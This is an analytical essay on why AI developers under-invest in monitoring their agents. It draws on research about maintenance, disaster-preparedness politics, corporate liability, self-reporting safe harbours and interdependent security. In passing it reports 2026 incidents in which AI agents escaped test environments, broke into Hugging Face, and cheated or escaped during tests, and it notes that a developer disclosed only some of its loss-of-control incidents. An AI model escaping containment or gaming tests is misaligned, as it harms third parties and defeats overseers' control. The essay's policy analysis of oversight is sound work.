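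A team at Du Pont turned a computer model of this cycle into a role-playing game. Players who put off maintenance kept costs low for a while, but then breakdowns mounted. Those who invested in it saw costs rise and running time fall before both improved. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants outside it. This was not a randomised trial, and plants with keener managers may have been more likely to join, but the comparison makes it better evidence than a success story alone.

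BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which would have ended many programmes, but managers had already seen the same thing happen in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. The members of one team had known for eight years that the refinery was burning off butane, and how to stop it. Fixing the problem took them two weeks and $5,000, and saved $1.5m a year.

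The refinery put the programme's total benefit at $43m a year for a cost of $320,000. Those figures come from industry conference papers and a personal communication, and are probably generous. BP had meanwhile announced that it would close the refinery, but in 1998 another company agreed to buy it and keep it running. At Du Pont, company-wide job cuts weakened the programme despite estimated savings of more than $350m a year.

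The model's account of neglect applies to AI more easily than its account of recovery. A developer that stops reviewing logs so it can finish training a model saves those hours immediately, and its alert rules become outdated only gradually as its agents change. But managers at the Lima refinery could see within a few years whether maintenance was working, because the refinery had so many pump failures (more than 640 in 1991). Serious AI failures are too rare to give a developer the same feedback, so a company that had neglected its monitoring could find it harder to recognize its mistake than the refinery did.

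### Whether voters reward preparedness

Governments pay for some detection and can require companies to pay for the rest. Their incentive to do so depends partly on whether voters give them credit. Healy and Malhotra examined this question for natural disasters in the United States in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). One obstacle to credit they list is that nobody can observe how much damage a flood would have done without the flood defences, whereas someone who receives a relief payment knows what it is worth.

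They combined county-level results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families, and preparedness, such as flood control, protection against beach erosion and planning for earthquakes. They tested whether the president's party did better in counties where the government had spent more in the three years before the election. They controlled for each county's disaster damage, the party's previous share of the vote, lasting differences between counties, and national swings from one election to the next.

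Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 a person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reward even a fifth as large as the one for relief.

Yet preparedness spending seems to have been an excellent investment. Counties that had received 1% more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47bn per cycle, while preparedness spending averaged $670m over two cycles, so an extra $6.7m of spending avoided about $49m of damage in a single cycle, or $7.37 for every dollar. Healy and Malhotra then added the benefits in later cycles, using a 4% interest rate and assuming that projects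 lose 6% of their effectiveness each year, and arrived at a total of about $15 per dollar.

The $15 figure is uncertain. The margin of error on the damage estimate alone implies a range of about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down may be worth less. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of $4 to $15. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $195m a year on preparedness and more than $3bn a year on relief. At any value in these ranges, that was too little spending on preparedness, unless the next dollar would have been far less productive than the average one.

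It is less clear that voters ignored preparedness *because* its benefits were hard to see. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no detectable credit for relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, even though its results were easy to see. Voters may simply prefer money for themselves to public goods of any kind. The two explanations are hard to separate because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

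Healy and Malhotra also found that voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main explanation. Voters did not reward unusually large projects either.

Publicity may help, judging by one federal program. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, ran Project Impact, which gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1m and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' share of the vote was 1.9% higher in counties with the program than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain that, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge.

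### What voters say when somebody asks them

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Later researchers asked people directly and got a different answer.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100m between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government does. People who had lived through disasters gave no more than others, whether the researchers measured exposure by respondents' own accounts or by records of damage and injuries in their counties.

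People gave more to preparedness when they were told how much it could save. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100bn to $7bn. That group gave preparedness an average of about $50m, compared with $44m among people who had not read this. Telling people about the kinds of relief available had no effect. The increase was modest given the size of the claimed saving, and the survey does not show whether it lasted. But the result fits the idea that the benefits of prevention are unseen, since flood victims see the damage but not how much of it prevention would have avoided.

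Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. However, the legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. If legislators assume that voters do not care about preparedness, they have little reason to publicise their work on it, so voters hear little about work they might reward.

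*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the opposite. The preference held among Trump voters, people with little trust in government, and respondents given arguments for the other side. A second survey in 2023 gave similar results, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain them.

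Respondents also rated how likely they would be to vote for an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Some of the governors had increased spending on prevention or relief, paying for it with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Increasing prevention spending won 3.3 times as much extra support as increasing relief spending.

People can be more public-spirited in a survey than in a voting booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which legislators asked voters to approve spending on disaster preparedness alone. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. This is useful evidence, but the sample is small, and politicians choose when to hold a referendum. One of the measures, a California flood-protection bond, passed in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had made the danger vivid.

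The two sets of findings are compatible. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted given what they already knew about federal spending, which was probably very little in the case of preparedness. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done, and a referendum presents the proposal to voters directly. Both methods inform voters about prevention they would normally not notice. The claim that voters do not value prevention now looks doubtful, but the finding that presidents gained no votes from it still stands.

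If voters are merely uninformed, publicity might be enough to win their support for prevention, whereas officials would have to act against their own electoral interests if voters were indifferent. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the money is not wasted, the project has support from both parties, and officials explain what it is for. But avoiding a backlash is easier than winning votes. Officials may also find AI monitoring harder to explain than a levee, and none of these researchers asked people about AI.

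### The argument about hidden warning signs

If visible failures create the demand for safety, work that prevents those failures could reduce that demand. Some people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI have made this argument since the Hugging Face breach.

According to one argument, a company spends on safety until its failures no longer drive away customers or provoke regulators. If a charity then pays for research that prevents some of those failures, the company has less reason to spend its own money, and overall safety ends up about where it started. Governments also respond to the failures they can see, so they too will do less.

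The research could do net harm if it removes small, visible failures but leaves the causes of rare, catastrophic ones in place, because the small failures might have led somebody to deal with those causes. People who accept this argument generally favour research that companies have no commercial reason to do, or political work that prepares lawmakers to act after the next incident, rather than letting systems fail.

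Hardly anyone noticed the break-ins of May 2026, whereas the July breach prompted official action. This contrast gives the argument some support.

But the argument depends on failures reliably producing demand for prevention, and the evidence from natural disasters is against that. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had been through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than other people. Healy and Malhotra found that counties with more disaster damage received significantly more relief but not significantly more preparedness spending. A few prominent disasters, such as Katrina, seem to have changed policy, at least for a time, but ordinary ones mostly led to payments for the victims. Allowing failures to happen would therefore be an unreliable way to raise demand for safety, and it would harm bystanders such as Hugging Face.

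A warning can come without a harmful failure. Monitoring can catch an agent leaving its test environment before it reaches anyone else's systems, and a published account gives lawmakers and other developers much of the information they would have gotten from a successful attack. Bechtel and Mannino's experiment is mildly encouraging because a few sentences of information shifted people's preferences, although personal experience had not.

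The reply works only if developers share their findings outside the company. If the figures in California's lawsuit are right, OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. When a developer catches a failure and fixes it without telling anyone, it looks to outsiders as if nothing went wrong, and the argument about hidden warning signs applies in full.

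## Why a developer may gain little from finding its own failures

A developer might decide against a monitoring system even if its managers knew exactly how many failures it would prevent. Much of the benefit would go to people outside the company, and prosecutors or plaintiffs could use the system's findings against the company. According to Bengio and colleagues, most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in early 2026. The amount of monitoring therefore depended largely on what a developer stood to gain from it.

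### Losses that fall on other people

The hypothetical $20m-a-year monitoring system saves society an expected $50m a year by halving the 5% annual chance of a $2bn loss. Suppose the developer would bear only a fifth of the loss, or $400m, and its customers and bystanders such as Hugging Face would bear the rest. The system would then save the developer an expected $10m a year (2.5% of $400m), half of what it costs. A developer that cares only about profit would not build it, and society would miss out on a net gain of $30m a year.

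The developer would break even if it bore 40% of the loss. Courts and regulators can raise its share by making it pay for the harm it causes. Since they will not trace every failure to the company responsible, the penalty has to be larger than the harm. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) sets out the standard formula, which is the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the authorities catch half of all failures, the penalty for a $2bn loss should be $4bn, so that the company expects to pay $2bn for each failure.

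However, a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a developer owns $600m, courts always hold it liable, and monitoring would again cut the annual chance of failure from 5% to 2.5%.

| Loss from a failure | Most the developer can pay | Annual saving to society | Annual saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
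| $200m | $200m | $5m | $5m |
| $600m | $600m | $15m | $15m |
| $2bn | $600m | $50m | $15m |
| $20bn | $600m | $500m | $15m |

Once the possible loss exceeds $600m, any further increase gives the developer no more reason to monitor. The developer would turn down the $20m system even if it halved the risk of a $20bn catastrophe. A much richer company could cover a $2bn loss, but probably not the worst outcomes people fear from AI.

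One remedy is to penalise companies that don't monitor properly and excuse those that do. The developer would then buy the $20m system, because doing so would remove its entire 5% chance of losing $600m, an expected loss of $30m a year. Arlen and Kraakman note that such rules may work better than strict liability (liability regardless of fault) when companies might be unable to pay. But a court has to know what proper monitoring is, and nobody has much experience of monitoring AI agents. Liability insurance can also help, since the insurer is able to pay.

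### What customers will pay for

A developer may recover part of the value of safety through its prices. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to one AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the AI model gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers. The provider loses nothing directly but can charge more for a safer model.

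The model has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The provider's training benefits every firm, so it is worth more when there are more firms. With enough firms, the provider may do so much training that the firms do none themselves. But the provider pays for its training before it negotiates the fees and then has to share the gain with the firms, so it may do less training than would maximise the industry's total profits. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more training, but each bargains only over its own fee.

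Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and captures half of the gain, the benefit of its training data grows with the square root of the amount of data, and the firms also do some training of their own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider does only about a quarter of the safety training that the industry as a whole would want.

Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. A travel agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The agency counts that business as a gain, although it is mostly a transfer between firms. But fiercer competition can reduce total spending on safety, because it shrinks the profits that make safety worth paying for.

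Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that accidents hurt the firms that pay for the AI. But the July breach hurt a bystander, and most of the attack came from an internal AI model that no customer was paying for. Prices are therefore likely to encourage monitoring of released products more than monitoring of models in training and testing.

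### How looking can raise the bill

A developer also has to consider who else will learn what its monitor finds. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that monitoring can leave a company worse off. Monitoring lowers the company's expected penalties by reducing the number of failures, but raises them by creating evidence of the failures that still happen. If the second effect is larger, a company that wants to minimise its costs will not monitor.

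Suppose a developer has one failure a year. Without monitoring, the authorities discover 10% of failures, and the penalty for each one they discover is $100m. A $5m monitoring system would halve the number of failures, but the authorities would discover 60% of those that remained.

| Developer's choice | Failures a year | Share that come to light | Penalty for each | Expected penalties | Cost of monitoring | Total |
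|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 1 | 10% | $100m | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Monitoring, with the full penalty | 0.5 | 60% | $100m | $30m | $5m | $35m |
| Monitoring, with a lower penalty for reporting | 0.5 | 60% | $10m | $3m | $5m | $8m |

With the full penalty, monitoring prevents half of the failures but more than triples the developer's costs. Doubling the penalty to $200m would widen the gap, with total costs of $20m without monitoring and $65m with it. Because monitoring makes each failure six times as likely to be discovered, it would lower the expected penalties only if it prevented more than five-sixths of failures. To cover its own $5m cost as well, it would have to prevent about 92% of them at the original $100m penalty.

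Arlen and Kraakman reach the same result with a company whose staff might commit fraud. If the company does not monitor, five employees commit fraud, and each has a one-in-five chance of being caught by the authorities. If it monitors, only three commit fraud, but each has a one-in-two chance of being caught. Monitoring therefore raises the expected number of fines from 1 to 1.5, so the company prefers not to monitor, whatever the size of the fine.

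Even when monitoring lowers a company's penalties, the company may gain much less than society. In a variant of the example, monitoring cuts the number of frauds from five to two and raises the chance of detection from a fifth to a third. Society avoids three frauds, but the expected number of penalties falls only from one to two-thirds. If the penalty is three times the harm, as the standard formula requires when the authorities catch a third of offenders, the company saves only the equivalent of the harm from one fraud. Tripling the penalty would close this gap, but it would also push the company to overspend on other kinds of prevention and to produce too little.

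The argument holds only if a company's findings might reach outsiders. Arlen and Kraakman list several ways this can happen. Prosecutors can subpoena a company's records, some laws make managers personally liable if they fail to report certain violations, and others provide rewards for informants. In one case, the US government used the trading firm Princeton Newport's own records and taped phone calls as evidence of alleged wrongdoing.

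Arlen and Kraakman mainly consider deliberate misconduct by employees, which monitoring reduces by making staff afraid of getting caught. A developer's monitoring instead reduces failures by letting engineers find and repair their causes. The arithmetic is the same in both cases because it depends only on how many failures monitoring prevents and how many it exposes.

AI monitoring creates plenty of evidence that could be used against the developer. The voluntary federal practices for developers of October 2026 include keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what agents did and analysing root causes. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, making it as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In its lawsuit, California cites incidents that OpenAI itself had told investigators about.

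But Arlen's argument probably explains little of the under-monitoring before July 2026, because developers had few penalties to fear under the laws then in force. A better explanation is that others bore the losses. As lawsuits and enforcement increase, fear of creating evidence could become a more important reason, and a government that responds to incidents only by raising penalties may reduce monitoring.

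### A lower penalty for those who report

Reducing the penalty for self-reported failures can make monitoring worthwhile, as the last row of the table shows. If the penalty falls to $10m for failures that the developer reports itself, monitoring costs a total of $8m, compared with $10m for not looking.

That $10m is also the most a developer would willingly pay to report a failure it had found, because staying silent carries a 10% chance of a $100m penalty, an expected cost of $10m. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) studied schemes that give offenders a reason to come forward. The authorities save the money they would have spent finding those offenders, and the offenders face a certain penalty instead of a chance of a much larger one. A company that dislikes risk is better off with the certain penalty, even though the average payment is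 the same.

A discount therefore need not weaken deterrence. A company expects a failure to cost $10m whether it plans to report it or keep quiet, so it has as much reason to prevent the failure as it would without the discount.

The $8m total for a developer that pays to monitor for its own failures assumes that the failures the monitor misses are never discovered. If the authorities discovered a tenth of those and charged the full $100m for each, the developer's costs would rise by $2m, to the same $10m as without monitoring. To make monitoring clearly worthwhile, the government would have to further reduce the penalty for reported failures or punish companies that do not monitor.

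US authorities had adopted versions of both approaches by the mid-1990s. Sentencing guidelines introduced in 1991 reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes, and the Environmental Protection Agency said it would generally not bring criminal charges against companies that took appropriate steps to deter, report and correct violations. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states protected companies' environmental audits in some way, such as by limiting their use as evidence. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that neither the guidelines nor the state protections gave companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

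### What companies do with bad news

Direct evidence that penalties discourage monitoring is scarce because nobody can count the failures that companies chose not to look for. It is easier to study what companies do once they know about a problem.

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 cyberattacks on 156 companies listed on US stock markets between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before or when outsiders discovered it. In 47, the company had known for at least two days and kept quiet until outsiders found out. The other 86 cases fit neither description.

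Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed a cyberattack, but by 3.56% in the month after outsiders exposed one that the company had withheld. Amir and colleagues infer that companies had hidden the more damaging attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, but two other measures suggest that the withheld attacks were worse: the companies' own damage estimates, and an index based on the type of data stolen, the number of records and the source of the breach.

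The paper also estimates how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose an attack. When a company says nothing, investors discount its shares a little in case it is hiding one. In the model, this discount equals the probability that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager who wants to keep the share price up will disclose only attacks that would lower the price by less than the discount.

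The discount is therefore equal to the damage from the worst attack that a manager would disclose. Amir and colleagues assume that the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and this maximum, which makes the maximum twice the average:

probability = (2 × 0.72%) ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%.

Managers thus seem to disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. This estimate is rough, and the true probability is higher if part of the 3.56% fall was punishment for concealment. The sample also contains no attacks that stayed secret, so it can't show how often companies succeed in hiding them.

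A similar threshold could help explain why AI companies' disclosures clustered in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders had more reason to suspect other developers, and Anthropic announced its own break-ins nine days later. But Anthropic may simply have learned from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that litigation is probably the real reason companies stay silent about attacks, since lawsuits follow almost every disclosure. Yet companies in high-tech industries, which it treats as facing a greater risk of lawsuits, were more likely to disclose. Both can be true if companies stay silent for fear of being sued over a breach but disclose for fear of being sued over a cover-up. The effect of more litigation on disclosure would then depend on which kind of lawsuit increases.

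The study covers disclosure, not how hard companies looked. The companies in it were also the victims of attacks, whereas a developer whose agents attack somebody else is the likely defendant and so has more reason to keep quiet.

Some evidence links lower penalties to better behaviour. In 2011, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reported that companies which disclosed their own environmental violations to US regulators later improved their compliance, and that regulators shifted their scrutiny elsewhere. This suggests that regulators can use self-reports to identify companies that police themselves. But companies chose whether to report, so those that did may have been more conscientious to begin with.

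### Reasons to look anyway

Some developers monitored their agents before any law clearly required it, so not all their incentives discourage finding failures. A developer needs accurate test results to know what it is selling, and an agent that cheats or escapes during a test spoils those results. Customers also put pressure on developers, especially when the failures harm them. Arlen and Kraakman note that the market may then punish a company that finds a problem and fails to report it.

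Investors can push in the same direction when they pay close attention. Amir and colleagues found that companies that did not disclose attacks had fewer analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. Analysts make a hidden attack more likely to be discovered, which makes silence riskier. AI developers may face more such scrutiny as they list their shares. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing by late October 2026, according to Hoefer's article. But scrutiny could also make managers more anxious about bad news, and analysts can see a share price much more easily than a gap in a developer's logs.

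A company also has limited control over whether its staff disclose the failures they notice. Engineers may tell a regulator or a journalist. In Arlen and Kraakman's analysis, managers who had no part in the wrongdoing may report it if the penalty for silence would reduce the company's profits and therefore their pay. Staff can reveal only what they have seen, so a company that fears leaks has another reason not to look for failures.

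US courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it, so a developer that avoids learning about its failures takes a legal risk. The risk is greater for a developer that ignores an alert or turns off a working monitor than for one that never bought a monitor. If the developer never bought one, a plaintiff has to show that it was avoiding the knowledge on purpose and was not just careless or short of money.

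These pressures work best for failures that someone outside the company would notice anyway. They are weaker for near misses and incidents inside a test environment, which may not injure a customer or make an investor suspicious.

### The objection to safe harbours

Lower penalties for self-reporting are a form of safe harbour, which GovAI recommends piloting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Aviation has long offered some immunity to people who report their own mistakes.

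Critics can reasonably object that a safe harbour excuses negligence. A developer could skimp on safeguards, let its agents attack somebody, file a prompt report and face almost no penalty. If reporting the July breach had protected OpenAI from all consequences, the company would have had less reason to respond to warnings like the June alert that its staff did not act on.

In the example, complete immunity for reported failures would make monitoring cheap, but the developer would have no financial reason to prevent those failures. Arlen and Kraakman therefore argue against letting companies off entirely. They favour a high penalty that is reduced when a company monitors, investigates and reports, but that still makes the company pay for the harm it causes.

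Such a scheme can encourage reporting without reducing the original penalty. Suppose a developer that monitors and reports still pays the full $100m for each failure, while one that neglects monitoring or hides a failure pays $1.1bn. Without monitoring, the developer expects to pay $110m a year. That total falls to $35m if it monitors and reports, and to $38m if it monitors but hides what it finds and the authorities still discover a tenth of the hidden failures. Monitoring and reporting therefore costs the developer least.

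Many developers, however, could not pay $1.1bn. For them, the government has to rely more on reducing the penalty for those who report, which weakens deterrence somewhat. IAPS suggests an alternative, at least for a voluntary scheme: developers pay a sum in advance and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. The money is then available even if the company later runs short.

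A safe harbour can also be narrow. It could reduce a regulator's fines but leave victims free to sue, or stop courts from using a report as evidence but let them use the company's original logs. The government could limit it to failures that the company reports before anyone else finds them. OpenAI would not have qualified for the July breach under that rule, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack first.

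But narrower protection gives companies less reason to disclose failures. If a developer mainly fears a lawsuit from a victim or a state attorney general, the promise of a smaller fine from a regulator will not reassure it much. Protecting it from those lawsuits would encourage it to disclose more, but victims might then have to bear losses that the developer caused. This problem is smallest for near misses, where nobody has been hurt, so they are a sensible place for governments to start.

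## Free riding between companies

A near-miss report can help every developer that reads it, but the company that files it bears the cost and the embarrassment. Developers may therefore all want a good reporting system while each hopes that its rivals will supply the money and the reports. This problem would remain even if AI failures harmed only the developers.

### A shared reporting body

Suppose ten developers could set up a body that collects their near misses, investigates the serious ones and shares the lessons. It would cost $60m a year and be worth $10m a year to each developer, or $100m in total. The industry would gain a net $40m a year, before counting any benefit to the public.

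If the benefit is proportional to the budget, each dollar produces $1.67 of benefit for the industry, but only 17 cents of that goes to the developer that paid. A developer that cares only about profit will therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do. If all ten contribute nothing, each misses a net gain of $4m, which is its $10m benefit minus its $6m share of the cost.

The incentives change if the body needs the full $60m to open. If one developer drops out, the other nine can cover its share by paying $6.7m each and still gain more than they pay. Seven would still gain at $8.6m each, and six would break even at $10m each. Each developer is therefore tempted to be one of the three or four that don't pay, but if five refuse, the body never opens. Pledges that bind only once enough others have signed would keep companies from wasting their money, but would not stop them from holding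 out.

The body could also restrict its findings to members. A developer would then have to pay $6m to get $10m of value, so it would join. But sharing a report with one more company costs almost nothing, so excluding non-members wastes some of the benefit, and a small developer that can't afford the fee might have the next accident. A compulsory levy avoids this. After the 2008 crisis, financial regulators spread the cost of a shared record in a similar way, by requiring firms to obtain standard identifiers.

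### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The reporting body's value depends on the total that the developers contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good can instead depend on the smallest contribution or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this distinction to the reliability of computer systems.

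In Varian's model, a company adds effort until one more dollar brings it just one dollar of expected benefit, ignoring any benefit to others. Suppose, for example, that $X million of effective effort is worth $2√X million to each developer.

The value of pooled incident records depends on the total contributed, because every extra report improves everyone's picture of which failures are common. If an extra dollar is worth 1/√X dollars to each developer when the pool holds $X million, nobody will add to the pool once it reaches $1m, however many developers there are. But the best total for *n* developers together is $*n*² million, which is $4m for two and $100m for ten. Varian shows that when companies differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for everything and the rest free ride. Real companies probably don't free ride this completely.

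The problem is different when everyone's protection depends on the company that contributes least. If developers share a set of secret test questions, one careless company can leak them and spoil the test for everyone. Each developer in the example is willing to spend up to $1m on security, which is also the best amount for the industry. But a developer that expects another to spend only $200,000 gains nothing by spending more, so the industry can get stuck at any level of spending below $1m. When companies differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs limits how much the others have reason to spend, and a larger group is more likely to include such a company.

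A benchmark, meaning a standard test of what a model can do, is closer to a best shot. One good benchmark can serve every developer, and a second that measures the same thing adds little. The same goes for a thorough investigation of one attack. In the example, one developer spends $1m and the other nine spend nothing, when one developer ought to spend $100m on behalf of all ten. A developer may also end up building the test when a research group might have built it more cheaply, because the research group has less reason to pay for it.

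| What determines safety | Example in AI detection | What companies tend to do | Result with ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Pooled incident records | Leave it to whoever has most to gain | $1m in total instead of $100m |
| Smallest effort | Security of shared test questions | Match the least careful company | Up to the ideal $1m each, but possibly much less |
| Largest effort | A benchmark or an investigation | Wait for somebody else | $1m by one company instead of $100m |

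The order in which companies commit also matters. When the result depends on the sum of their efforts, a company that moves first can announce that it will contribute nothing and leave the work to another. Varian finds that total effort is then no higher, and sometimes lower, than if all the companies had decided at once. Moving first helps when the result depends on the smallest effort, because a company that sets a high standard can expect the others to match it as far as their own interests allow. A developer's public promise to monitor its agents strictly may therefore do more good than a promise about how much it will pay into a common fund.

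The theory has some laboratory support. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), players who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts in all three cases. The behavior of players who chose at the same time only partly matched its predictions.

The best legal remedy also depends on how the companies' efforts combine. Where the sum of their efforts counts, Varian proposes fining the company that could have reduced the risk at the lowest cost, with the fine equal to everyone else's losses. Where the smallest effort counts, every company has to take care, but a company that expects full compensation for a failure has no reason to do so. In that case, courts do better to set a minimum standard and hold only the companies below it liable.

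### When one company's monitoring depends on another's

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies companies that can guard against their own failures but not each other's. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening catches a bomb in a bag the airline checks in itself, but not in a bag that arrives from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt or London.

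AI developers are in a similar position if one company's failure can cause losses at another. For instance, an escaped agent might damage a platform that both companies use, or lead a government to halt every developer's tests.

Suppose there are two developers, and each can pay $19m for monitoring that prevents all its own failures. Without monitoring, a developer has a 20% chance of a failure that costs it $100m, and a 10% chance of causing a $100m loss at the other company. As in the airline model, a company can suffer the loss only once. The expected costs are:

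| | B monitors | B does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **A monitors** | A: $19m, B: $19m | A: $29m, B: $20m |
| **A does not monitor** | A: $20m, B: $29m | A: $28m, B: $28m |

If B monitors, A does too, because monitoring costs $19m and going without it carries an expected loss of $20m. If B doesn't monitor, A is better off not monitoring either. Monitoring would cost A $19m and still leave it with an expected loss of $10m from B's failures, for a total of $29m. Without monitoring, A expects to lose $20m from its own failures. It also has an 80% chance of avoiding those failures and remaining exposed to the $10m expected loss from B's, which adds $8m and brings the total to $28m.

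Monitoring is therefore worth $20m to A if B also monitors, but only $18m if B doesn't, because B might cause the loss anyway. Since monitoring costs $19m, there are two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which neither company gains by changing course alone: both monitor, or neither does. Each is $9m better off if both monitor than if neither does, but a company that doubts the other will monitor will sensibly decline.

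This is easier to fix than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. At $19m, a credible assurance that B will monitor is enough for A to monitor too. If monitoring cost $24m, the developers would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still prefer $24m each to $28m each, but A would skip monitoring even if it were certain that B would go ahead.

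A small fine for failing to monitor would also work. If it were slightly more than $1m, monitoring would be the better choice in every case, and the government would never have to collect the fine. A subsidy of the same size would have the same effect, but the government would have to pay it. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that trade associations could require members to screen bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that don't. For AI, testing contractors could perhaps refuse to work for developers that don't monitor their agents.

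### How a few companies can tip the rest

With more companies, some can move first and bring the others along. Suppose there are ten developers, and the 10% chance that an unmonitored one harms another company is spread evenly over the other nine. In Kunreuther and Heal's formula, monitoring is then worth

$20m × (1 − 0.1/9)ᵐ

to a developer, where *m* is the number of other developers that do not monitor.

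| Other developers that do not monitor | Value of monitoring | Worth $19m? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $18.1m | No |
| 7 | $18.5m | No |
| 5 | $18.9m | No |
| 4 | $19.1m | Yes |
| 0 | $20.0m | Yes |

Once five of the ten developers monitor, each of the other five has only four unmonitored neighbours and gains by monitoring too. The difficulty is getting the first five to start. If nobody followed, the first would lose about $0.9m, the next about $0.7m, and so on down to $0.1m for the fifth. Anyone who guaranteed to cover those losses, about $2.5m in total, could move all ten to monitoring and save them a combined $87m a year. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest.

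Tipping is much harder when one failure can hurt everybody. A bomb destroys one plane, whereas a virus on one computer can spread to a whole network. If each unmonitored developer had a separate 10% chance of harming each of the others, monitoring would be worth $20m × 0.9ᵐ to a developer with m rivals that don't monitor. That is $7.7m if none of its nine rivals monitor, and $18m if all but one do. The tenth developer would start monitoring only after all the others had, so no small group could tip the rest.

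The airline version better describes an agent that breaks into a single company, while the network version better describes a loss of public trust or a government order that affects the whole industry. Since much of the cost of the 2026 incidents came from the reaction to them, I expect voluntary tipping to be difficult, though regulators could make it unnecessary by requiring every company to monitor.

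The model also assumes that companies know these numbers. A developer that estimated its own chance of failure at 18% instead of 20% would value monitoring at only $18m, and would refuse to pay $19m for it even if all its rivals were already monitoring.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that a large share of websites use to encrypt traffic. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in the published code for about two years before engineers at Google and at the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found it.

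Finding such a flaw is a best-shot problem, because one careful review protects everyone, but hardly anyone had paid for a review. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, wrote that month that the foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from contracts, but only one person worked on the software full time.

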